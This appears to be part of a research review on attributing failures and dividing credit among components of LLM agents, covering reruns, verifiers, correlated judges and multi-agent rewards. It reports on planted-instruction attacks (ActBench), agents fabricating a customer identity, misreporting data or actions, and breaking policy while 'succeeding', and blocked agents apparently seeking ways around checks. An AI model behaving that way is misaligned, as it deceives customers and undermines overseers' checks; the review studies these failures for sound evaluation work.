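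*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rerun to improve the diagnosis. It picks a suspected step, reruns the agent with a correction written for that diagnosis, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence when making the final attribution. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model, with the largest gains on runs that used structured tools.

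REFLECT also has controls that the other two lack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe tests with a placebo message and with a correction at the wrong step. If these rescued as many runs as the proper correction, the rescues couldn't be credited to the diagnosis. The main reruns used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2, so the comparison isn't exact (a higher temperature makes a model's output more varied).

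A poor placebo can make a repair look better than it is. In the code-repair experiment of *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), the lines chosen for the placebo could fall entirely within a docstring, a description that doesn't affect what the program does. This weakened the control, because rewriting a docstring could hardly fix a bug.

Other experiments suggest that general advice adds little to a second attempt. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) studied 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks and found that asking agents to reflect, or giving them a critic's feedback, was not consistently better than starting again. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared retries with and without a diagnosis on 1,068 failures. The diagnosis raised the success rate from 15.1% to 18.5%, a small gain that is unlikely to be luck in a sample this large. The gain was small partly because at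 most 16% of the failures had any correct steps before the first identifiable error, so repairing the rest meant solving the whole problem again.

Sometimes a failed run has no faulty step. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a point partway through a run with the chance from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point from which failure had become more likely, while 5 were already failures from the start, so the agent probably couldn't do the task. The other 7 gave unstable results.

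*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) emphasises that developers who want to keep a repair also need to test it on runs that were already successful. Suppose the shop's agent fails on 100 of 1,000 requests, and a new instruction fixes 30 of those failures. If the same instruction breaks 5% of the 900 successful runs, the shop loses 45 successes and ends up with 15 fewer than before.

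### Checking the replay itself

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with an executed counterfactual. The investigator restores a saved state of the system, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets it continue. Someone who only reads the trace and labels it can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept attributions from a cheaper method if its developers had validated it against such reruns, which matters for companies that can't replay every failure.

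One of their measurements, which used ActBench, shows how misleading a count of failures can be. ActBench is a collection of agent runs in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Of 9,199 runs with unsafe actions, 84.9% involved instructions planted in a response from a service, with the rest in local files, memory or tool descriptions. But almost the same share of the labelled tasks, 225 of 266 or 84.6%, had instructions planted in service responses, so the count doesn't show that agents follow instructions from services too readily.

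After adjusting for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. That interval is too wide to tell whether the location makes agents more or less likely to obey. Similarly, an agent that handles 85% of the shop's requests would probably account for about 85% of its failures even if it were no worse than the others.

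A saved state can look complete but lack something that affects what happens next. In their second measurement, Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of an environment where tools fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script to remove the model's own variation. They restored each snapshot, started the program with the original random seed, and compared the result with the live run. The restored run differed from the live one in 9 of 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%.

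The snapshots' hashes (digital fingerprints of the saved data) matched exactly, but the snapshots didn't include the program's position in its stream of random numbers. A restored run went back to the start of the stream, so tool failures fell on different calls. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position too, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each snapshot started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 states. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried each failed call until it worked and always reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such differences would affect a language model, which might change its plan after a failed call.

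They therefore propose a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the original run and restored runs with nothing edited. The agreement needed depends on the claim. A claim that one change would have altered this particular run, with the same tool failures on the same calls, requires an exact replay. A claim that a change lowers the share of wrong refunds requires only that unedited reruns produce the same distribution of outcomes as the live system. Random failures can then differ between runs, as long as they are equally likely with and without the change.

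According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of DoVer, REFLECT, *Who&When Pro* and Causal Agent Replay reports a measured certificate. Even without one, a comparison between the edited and unedited runs can still be valid for the restored state if both runs start from it, but the original failure may have occurred in a different state.

### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose the developers want to know whether an instruction to quote the refund policy would help the verifier catch the planner's error. They restore the state before step 4 and run it 100 times with the old instructions and 100 times with the new ones. The agent wrongly pays in 20 of the first 100 reruns and 10 of the second. The estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is:

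√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.05

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. The new instruction probably helps, but the benefit could be tiny or close to 20 points. With 20 reruns in each condition and the same rates, the interval would run from −12 to 32 points, too wide for the developers to tell whether the instruction helps or hurts. With 400, it would run from 5 to 15 points.

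Before starting, the developers can estimate how many reruns they need. Let p₁ and p₂ be the expected rates of failure without and with the change. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reruns in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the verifier, this gives 196 reruns in each condition. With 100, the developers would miss a real drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% about half the time. The next table shows how many reruns are needed for changes centred on a 50% failure rate, where outcomes vary the most.

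| Change in failure rate | Effect | Reruns in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 40 points | 21 |
| 60% to 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 55% to 45% | 10 points | 389 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | 5 points | 1,565 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many reruns. By this standard, three reruns of one correction provide little evidence. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from 21% to 94%, according to the Wilson interval, a method for small samples that Shah also uses. With *ReplayRCA*'s five reruns per condition, the standard error for a single failure can be as high as 32 percentage points. So few reruns can still be useful when researchers average over many failures, but not for deciding what caused one of them.

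Rerunning the same few failures also can't replace studying more of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned an experiment with 288 saved states from 144 tasks, rerunning each state three times per condition. Because reruns from the same task tend to have similar results, they estimated that these 864 reruns would provide only as much information as 400 to 550 independent ones. The smallest effect the experiment could detect would then be about 8 to 10 points. They had put it at 4 to 5 points in an earlier draft of their plan, but found that this didn't follow from their own formula.

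Testing many steps also produces false positives. If an investigator compares 20 changes that have no effect with unedited reruns at the 5% level, on average one will appear to matter. A change that appears to matter in a first round of tests should therefore be tested again with new reruns, and only the second round should count as evidence.

### Side effects, hosted models and unrealistic edits

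Reruns can have real consequences. If the shop used its live refund tool to replay the original plan 100 times, it would pay the customer $120 about 20 more times. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using mocked tools, which imitate the real ones without moving money or sending messages. But a mock must handle calls that didn't occur in the original run. If the corrected plan requires a delivery record that the mock doesn't have, the rerun may fail for a reason unrelated to the plan.

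Even tools that only read information may return something different later. Resetting a database can also fail without warning. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the data in its memory instead. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

Using a model through a provider adds another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, and the answers differed in all four comparable pairs of calls. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee repeatability either. Shah explains that small rounding differences can depend on how many requests a provider processes together, and *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that identical reruns at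 temperature 0 changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of one model's questions. Running both conditions many times deals with this variation, but if the provider has updated the model since the failure, the reruns test the new model.

An edit can also create a situation that would never occur. If an investigator deletes a mistaken refund from the agent's history but leaves the payment in the customer's account, the agent sees money with no record of anyone sending it. Its behaviour may then reveal little about what it would have done if it had never paid. To study the full effect of the error, the investigator must restore the system to its state before the payment or correct both the history and the account.

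The apparent source of a correction matters too. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out the error. An investigator who inserts a correction as a user's message therefore changes both the information and its apparent source, and the change of source might account for some of the rescue.

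*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) tests whether correcting a coding agent's false claim leads it to fix the faulty patch it wrote afterward. The researchers replayed each run until just before the agent submitted the patch, then sent a message correcting the claim and asked for a revision. They intervened this late because restarting from the claim could have produced a completely different patch, which they could not have compared with the original defect. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the agent would have written if it had never made the claim.

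### When a helpful change doesn't identify a fault

The refund tool could also have stopped the shop's wrong payment by blocking any refund more than 30 days after delivery, although nobody had asked its developers to include that check. Rerunning the system with the check added would prevent the wrong payment every time, but this doesn't mean the existing tool was at fault. Ma and colleagues found that any of several different corrections could fix the same failed task.

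Fault also depends on what each component should have done with its inputs. The planner and the verifier both fell short of that standard, and no number of reruns can determine how to divide responsibility between them.

A rerun may also lead an investigator to blame a step for a problem that affects the whole run. CausalFlow requires agents to record their work as separate, labelled steps. In mathematics, a model that solved 88.1% of problems when answering freely solved 75.0% in this format, and CausalFlow's repairs raised the share back to 88.1%. The method attributed the repaired failures to individual steps, but the format probably caused many of them. Editing one step at a time could not reveal this, because every rerun kept the format.

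If a run still fails after one component is corrected, that component may still have contributed to the failure, because the run may contain a second error. The correction may also be badly written, or the agent may lack the tools to follow it, as in many of DoVer's inconclusive cases.

The component at fault may not be the best one to change. If the planner misreads policies in many ways, retraining or replacing it could take months, while adding a date check to the refund tool might take an afternoon. The check would prevent late refunds whichever component made the mistake, but it wouldn't fix the planner's other misreadings.

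## How can a component add value and risk at the same time?

A date check in the refund tool would stop the shop's agent from paying late refunds, but it might also block a customer who reported the damage in time and then waited two weeks for a reply. A single success rate can't show these mixed effects. Suppose two versions of the agent each handle 80 of 100 requests correctly. The first passes most of its failures to a person, so only 5 of the 20 are false passes. The second tells all 20 customers it fails that their request is complete, which leaves 15 more customers with a wrong result that nobody is looking into. The two versions could also differ in the harm done by their worst mistakes and in the cost of each run.

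### A plan before the task and a check after it

Zhang and colleagues measured success, false passes and cost separately for a planner and a verifier. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. A hidden scoring program checks whether each task ended correctly.

One plan in the planning experiment was for a customer exchanging a water bottle and a desk lamp. Its steps were to identify the customer, look up the order, find the new products and get explicit confirmation before making the exchange. The plans' gain over shuffled policy words was 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). It came mostly from tasks with more steps, where the gain was 13.0 points, compared with 2.1 on simpler tasks, though this split was exploratory. The shuffled words did no detectable harm compared with adding no text, so the gain isn't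 explained by the shuffled words confusing the agent.

The result is less secure than the interval suggests, because the interval includes zero without either of the two models that gained most. Also, a person wrote the plans in advance, and the paper doesn't record what that person knew about the tasks. The models' own plans helped less reliably. Compared with shuffled text, they raised one model's success by 17 points but gave the other three no clear benefit.

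The verifier worked at the other end of the task. After the agent had finished, the verifier read up to eight recent messages and decided whether to accept the result. It ran on the same model as the agent and couldn't see the database. These are the outcomes of 229 retail runs:

| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejected it | 16 | 83 |
| Verifier accepted it | 76 | 48 |
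| Agent never claimed to have finished | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 137 |

The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Without it, the same runs would have produced 131 false passes, so it cut the false-pass rate from 57.2% to 21.0%. The success rate doesn't reflect this improvement because the scoring program checks the database, which the verifier didn't change. However, 48 of the 124 accepted results were still wrong. In a small test with airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong results but withheld 7 of 17 correct ones.

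### Putting a price on a false pass

To compare the two components, Zhang and colleagues convert their effects into money. Let V be the value of a correct result and L the loss from a false pass. Let ΔP be the increase in the success rate compared with an agent that has neither component, ΔF the reduction in the false-pass rate, and ΔC the added cost per run. The net value of a component is then:

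NV = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

The next table applies the formula to tasks that change something, such as an order or a refund. The plan's gain in success is more than 7.17 points here because these figures come from a different set of runs, use an agent without added text as the baseline, and give each model equal weight.

| | Plan | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in success, ΔP | 0.1897 | 0.0655 |
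| Reduction in false passes, ΔF | 0.1675 | 0.4838 |
| Added cost, ΔC | $0.0041 | $0.0079 |
| Net value if a false pass costs $2 | $1.97 | $1.53 |
| Net value if a false pass costs $200 | $35.13 | $97.31 |

The net values are averages over three values of a correct result ($1, $5 and $20), which is equivalent to using V = $8.67. If each false pass causes a $2 loss, the plan's extra successes are worth $1.64 and its avoided false passes $0.335, leaving $1.97 after subtracting the plan's cost. The verifier's extra successes are worth $0.57 and its avoided false passes $0.97. At a loss of $200, the avoided false passes are worth $33.50 for the plan and $96.76 for the verifier, so the verifier now ranks above the plan.

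The ranking depends on the ratio of L to V. With these figures, the plan is worth more than the verifier when the loss from a false pass (L) is less than about 39% of the value of a correct result (V). When L is $2, the plan is worth more on average only because of the case where V is $20. The two components are worth almost the same when V is $5, and the verifier is worth about twice as much as the plan when V is $1.

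The calculation favours the verifier in two ways. First, it credits the verifier with a 6.55-point rise in success that the verifier couldn't have caused, since it acted only after the work was done. Zhang and colleagues show that removing this credit lowers the verifier's value at the $2 loss to $0.96 but doesn't change the ranking. Second, the formula counts correct results that the verifier withheld at full value. If those results are worth nothing to the customer, the verifier's value falls by roughly another $0.60 per run, to about $0.35.

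A larger problem is that rejecting a result doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the shop's agent has paid a wrong refund of $120, a verifier that reads the conversation afterwards can alert someone, but the money has gone. Suppose a false pass costs $200 and three quarters of that loss happens before the verifier acts. Each rejection then saves only $50, and the verifier is worth about $24 per run, less than the plan's $35. A plan that leads the agent to do the task correctly prevents the whole loss.

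Zhang and colleagues also tested a full harness that combined planning, repair, memory, tool coordination and verification. It avoided 49.8 points of false passes, compared with 48.4 for the verifier alone, but success fell by 4.1 points and the added cost was twelve times as high. At a loss of $200, the full harness was still worth $99.20, slightly more than the verifier, because running the models cost very little compared with the loss.

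### Checking each action before it happens

A verifier that approves each action in advance could stop the wrong refund from being issued. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, using two small open models on the earlier τ-bench. They compared a plain agent, one with a planner and a verifier at every turn, and a third whose verifier also had the company's rules. The verifier could reject up to three proposals per turn, after which the last one went through anyway. An audit program then checked whether each successful run had followed the rules.

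| Model and tasks | Success, plain agent | Success within the rules | Success with planner and rule-based verifier | Success within the rules | Tokens compared with plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
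| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The added components at least doubled the amount of text the models processed, and most successes still broke a rule. In one run of the plain agent, a customer didn't want to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this made-up identity, and the benchmark recorded a success.

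Sah and colleagues report that for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of proposals that broke the rules. They conclude that verifiers can detect violations but agents can't recover from a rejection. Their other figures don't fit this conclusion well. The audit found invented or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, yet the paper lists only 157 interventions across the 345 runs with the rule-based verifier, so the verifier must have missed many of the violations that the audit counted. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text can't easily determine where an identifier came from. They suggest a program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool call, but they didn't test it.

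The "tax" covers planning as well as verification, because the plain agent had neither. Giving the verifier the company's rules changed the token count by no more than about 6%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a single check at the end used less than 1% of the tokens. Much of the "tax" therefore comes from running several extra steps at every turn.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as "very low" because nobody has independently replicated it. The survey attributes the result to blocked agents looking for another way around the check. Sah and colleagues more often saw agents get stuck, failing to find a permitted alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. The right repair depends on the explanation, because evasion calls for tighter checks, while a stuck agent needs better advice on what to do next.

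### Successes that break the rules

Larger models also reach correct results by improper means, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge whether each agent followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A run passed their stricter test only if it succeeded and met all six requirements.

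| Model | Retail success | Retail, stricter test | Airline success | Airline, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but did worse on the stricter test, so a developer choosing between them by success rate would pick the model whose successes more often involved a violation.

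Cao and colleagues manually examined all 131 airline successes the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each model. This check provides little evidence about violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the tested models, which could have helped its score. The stricter test treats every violation as equally serious, whether the agent misstated a minor rule or took a forbidden action.

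The types of violation are more useful for choosing a repair. GPT-5's most common violation was acting against the policy (35%), Kimi's was misdescribing it (48%), and Mistral's was reporting false data (28%). A permission check on tool calls would address actions that break the policy, but not an agent that gives a customer the wrong rule.

These violations need a separate count from false passes because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a run can break a rule and still reach the right final state, in which case it isn't a false pass. A plan that raised success by telling the agent to skip the identity check would have a positive net value in their formula unless the developers added a term for violations.

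### How finance divides risk

Investors have long measured return and risk separately, because a holding can improve one and worsen the other, or improve both. Brinson attribution divides up return, and risk attribution divides up risk, usually measured as volatility (the standard deviation of returns). The volatilities of individual holdings don't simply add up, because losses on one can coincide with gains on another.

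The standard solution uses a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler. If doubling every holding doubles the portfolio's risk, the total risk equals the sum of each holding's size multiplied by its marginal contribution, the rate at which risk changes as that holding grows. For two holdings with portfolio weights x₁ and x₂, the total volatility σ is:

σ = x₁ × (∂σ/∂x₁) + x₂ × (∂σ/∂x₂)

University of Washington's *Econ 424/CFRM 462 Portfolio Risk Budgeting* gives the first holding's contribution as:

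(x₁²σ₁² + x₁x₂σ₁₂) / σ

Here σ₁ is the volatility of the first holding alone, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which equals the two volatilities multiplied together and by their correlation. Suppose an investor holds a share fund and a second fund that tends to rise when shares fall, with a correlation of −0.4:

| | Share fund | Second fund | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Expected return | 6% | 7% | 6.2% |
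| Volatility alone | 20% | 15% | 15.05% |
| Contribution to volatility | 15.73 points | −0.68 points | 15.05 points |

The second fund raises the portfolio's expected return and lowers its risk, even though the fund by itself is quite volatile, at 15%. An investor who looked only at that volatility would miss this.

Coleman and Litterman (2012), in *Quantitative Risk Management*, distinguish this marginal contribution from the effect of removing a holding completely. If the investor sells the second fund and keeps the cash, volatility rises to 16%, up 0.95 points rather than 0.68. If the money goes into the share fund instead, volatility rises to 20%. The effects of removing each holding completely don't generally add up to the total, as with the shop's planner and verifier.

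*Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) reviews several justifications for Euler's rule. Denault derived it from game theory, while Kalkbrener started from the requirement that no part contribute more risk than it would have alone. The share fund meets this requirement because it contributes 15.73 points, less than the 16 it would have without the second fund.

Analysts can also apply risk attribution to decisions. *A unified framework for performance and risk attribution* (Corazza and Menegazzo, 2012) describes a method that multiplies the volatility of each Brinson effect by its correlation with the portfolio's total excess return. These products add up to the volatility of that excess return. A manager's stock picks could therefore reduce risk if they tended to pay off in months when allocation lost money.

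As with a fund in a portfolio, a component's effect on risk depends on whether its failures coincide with those of the other components. But Euler's rule doesn't apply directly to AI components, because developers can't increase a planner by 1% the way an investor can buy 1% more of a fund.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose the shop has two checkers that each miss 10% of the agent's errors, and a result goes through only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second checker adds cost without catching anything the first missed. Testing the second checker alone would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

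For checkers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With *m* = 10%, this equals 1% plus 9% multiplied by ρ. A correlation of 0.39 gives 4.5%, more than four times the 1% for independent checkers. If the checkers never miss the same error, the correlation is slightly negative and together they catch every error.

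Adding a second verifier can catch more wrong results but also reject more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues' verifier accepted 39% of wrong retail results and rejected 17% of correct ones. If two such verifiers made independent mistakes, about 16% of wrong results would pass both, but 32% of correct results would be rejected by at least one.

In practice, language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second contradicts the first. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

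k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. At this level of correlation, no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% on that set, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, presumably because weaker judges outvoted it. Adding a checker with an equal vote can therefore make decisions worse, even if the checker is right more often than not.

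Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting on the main set.

Using checkers from different companies may help less than developers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger error correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average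 of 0.24 between different models. A different model is therefore usually a better second checker than a retrained copy, but it is still far from independent.

A checker that uses different evidence may add more value. In the shop, a short program could compare the delivery date with the refund limit without sharing a language model's tendency to misread the policy. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that averages such as the effective number of votes can miss the value of such a check, because that value may come from a few cases in which one vote changes the decision. The date program would agree with the other checkers on most refunds and matter only for the late ones.

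The way developers connect checkers can also make them less independent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating the work independently. A second checker that reads the first one's approval before deciding may repeat it. An agent and its verifier can also share a weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same model, so some of the 48 false passes may have come from shared misunderstandings, but they didn't test a verifier on a different model.

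### Harms too rare to divide

The net-value formula assigns the same loss, L, to every false pass. Suppose 99 of the shop's false passes cost $10 each and one exposes customer records at a cost of $10,000. A verifier that catches only 61 of the $10 false passes has a catch rate of 61%, but it prevents just $610 of the $10,990 in losses, or under 6%. Its value depends mainly on whether it catches the $10,000 false pass.

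Banks can divide this kind of risk among their business units by first calculating the bank's average loss in its worst cases, such as the worst 1%. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) explains that Euler's rule then gives each unit a share equal to its own average loss in the bank's worst cases. If the bank loses an average of $10 million in those cases, with $8 million from one unit and $2 million from another, these amounts are the units' contributions.

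With 1,000 days of records, the calculation uses only the worst 1%, or ten days, so one unusual day can change the shares considerably. It also requires losses that add up across units. The shop could apply it to departments or types of request, but the loss from a single wrong refund isn't the sum of a planner's loss and a verifier's loss.

Testing can't easily establish how often severe failures occur. If the shop runs 1,000 tests without a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If a severe failure costs $100,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to $300 per request, and the upper end of that range is more than any net value in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The developers would need about 235,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new component had halved the rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A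 shop with two severe failures a year can't meaningfully calculate what percentage each of five components contributed.

The alternative is to assess what a component could do. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores agents on the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10, how freely they act without human review, from 1 to 5, and how dangerous their tools are. The tool score is capped so that many harmless tools can't make an agent look high-risk. Under this approach, an agent that can pay refunds needs stricter tests than one that only looks up policies, even if neither has caused a serious loss.

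These scores rely on the judgement of the people who assign them. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework in a simulation of 17 agents, where a failure in one correctly blocked the six that depended on it. The simulation doesn't show whether agents with high scores cause more harm in practice.

Developers can still reduce severe harms without dividing responsibility for them among components. If the refund tool blocks refunds above $500 per order or $5,000 per day unless a person approves them, the shop limits its losses from unapproved refunds, whichever component causes the mistake. The same limits would delay some legitimate refunds, and the shop can measure those delays within weeks, long before it has seen enough severe failures to measure the benefit.

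## What happens when attributions are used to train or choose components?

Developers can turn an attribution into a training reward, or use it to decide whether to replace the model behind a component or drop the component altogether. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that attribution has limited practical value unless somebody can act on it. But acting on an attribution changes the system it described, and a way of dividing credit that works well in a report can work badly as a training target.

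### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions more likely when they lead to a high reward. The simplest reward for a team is the system's overall score, which every agent receives in full. Each agent's reward then depends on what all the others did, so the agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped.

A difference reward removes much of this noise. It equals the system's score minus the score with one agent's action replaced by a default. Let G be the score, u the actions of all the agents, and cᵢ the default action for agent *i*:

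Dᵢ = G(u) − G(u with agent *i*'s action replaced by cᵢ)

In the shop, the planner's default could be to pass on the customer's message without a plan, and the verifier's could be to accept everything. Each component's difference reward then equals the loss from removing it from the full agent, which is 30 points for the planner (from 75% to 45%) and 25 for the verifier.

Now suppose the planner tries shorter plans and success drops 10 points, to 65%. The planner's difference reward also drops 10 points, to 20, because the 45% doesn't depend on how the planner writes its plans. Any change in the planner's behaviour changes its reward and the system's score by the same amount.

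Together, the two rewards count the interaction between the parts twice. That would be a defect in a report that divides credit, but it does no harm in training, where each agent's reward only needs to reflect whether that agent's own change helped.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared three rewards in a simulation where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *y* visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest with six visitors. These are the results for a typical run after 2,000 weeks, when the best possible score was about 13.2:

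| Reward for each agent | System's score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| The whole system's score | 6.01 |
| An equal share of the night's value | 3.25 |

Agents that received the whole score also reached the best result eventually, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given difference rewards. When agents received equal shares, the results got worse over time. Six visitors on one night create a total value of 2.21, or 0.37 each. A seventh lowers the total to 2.18 but still receives a share of 0.31, whereas the difference reward for that visit is −0.03. Equal shares always add up to the system's score, as Shapley values add up to the total gain, but agents that tried to increase their shares lowered the score.

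### Counterfactual credit in deep learning

Calculating a difference reward usually requires a second run with the default action, and the right default isn't always clear. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that the reward stays aligned with the system's score whatever default developers choose, but some of the resulting rewards are easier to learn from than others.

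Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the idea into deep learning with a method known as COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's future reward from the full situation and every agent's action. Let Q(s, u) be that prediction in situation *s*, and πᵢ(a) the probability that agent *i* chooses action *a*. The agent's credit, called its advantage, is:

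Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a) × Q(s, u with agent *i*'s action replaced by a)

The sum runs over all the actions the agent could have taken, so the baseline reflects the agent's average behaviour instead of a default action. Suppose the planner writes detailed plans half the time and short plans otherwise, and the critic predicts success rates of 75% and 65%. The baseline is 70%, so a detailed plan gets +5 points and a short one gets −5. These comparisons use the critic's predictions, so they need no further runs.

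Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles from the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. With its counterfactual baseline, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles in the four scenarios. With an ordinary baseline instead, which predicts the team's reward without singling out any agent's action, it won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The counterfactual baseline added an average of 7 percentage points across the four scenarios, with 35 training runs per scenario.

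A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy. A language model's action can be a page of text, and there are too many possible pages to list. Methods for language models therefore usually remove an agent's contribution and check how this affects the result.

### Credit among language models

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver uses it to produce the answer. In their method, CCPO, the Thinker's credit is the result of the joint attempt minus the result when the Solver works alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to mark, so the Solver's reward combines the results with and without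 the Thinker.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward for all four models tested. Across five benchmarks, it scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons and lower in 5. The largest differences, from −12.5 to +15 points, were on a benchmark with only 40 problems. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. There was also little credit to assign, since removing the Thinker after training lowered scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

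*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) covers a larger team, in which a planner divides a research question among workers that search for information. Its method, SHARP, gives each agent a reward with three parts: whether the final answer was right, whether the agent's tool calls worked, and the agent's credit. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The worker formula is a leave-one-out calculation because it removes one worker from the full team, although the paper calls it a Shapley method.

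SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar system that rewards every agent for the final answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, the paper also tested credit for each role separately:

| Agents that receive credit | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

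The two kinds of credit add 0.60 and 1.00 points when used separately but 3.76 points when used together, an interaction effect of 2.16 points. A planner may benefit more from learning to divide the work well if the workers are also learning to do their parts well.

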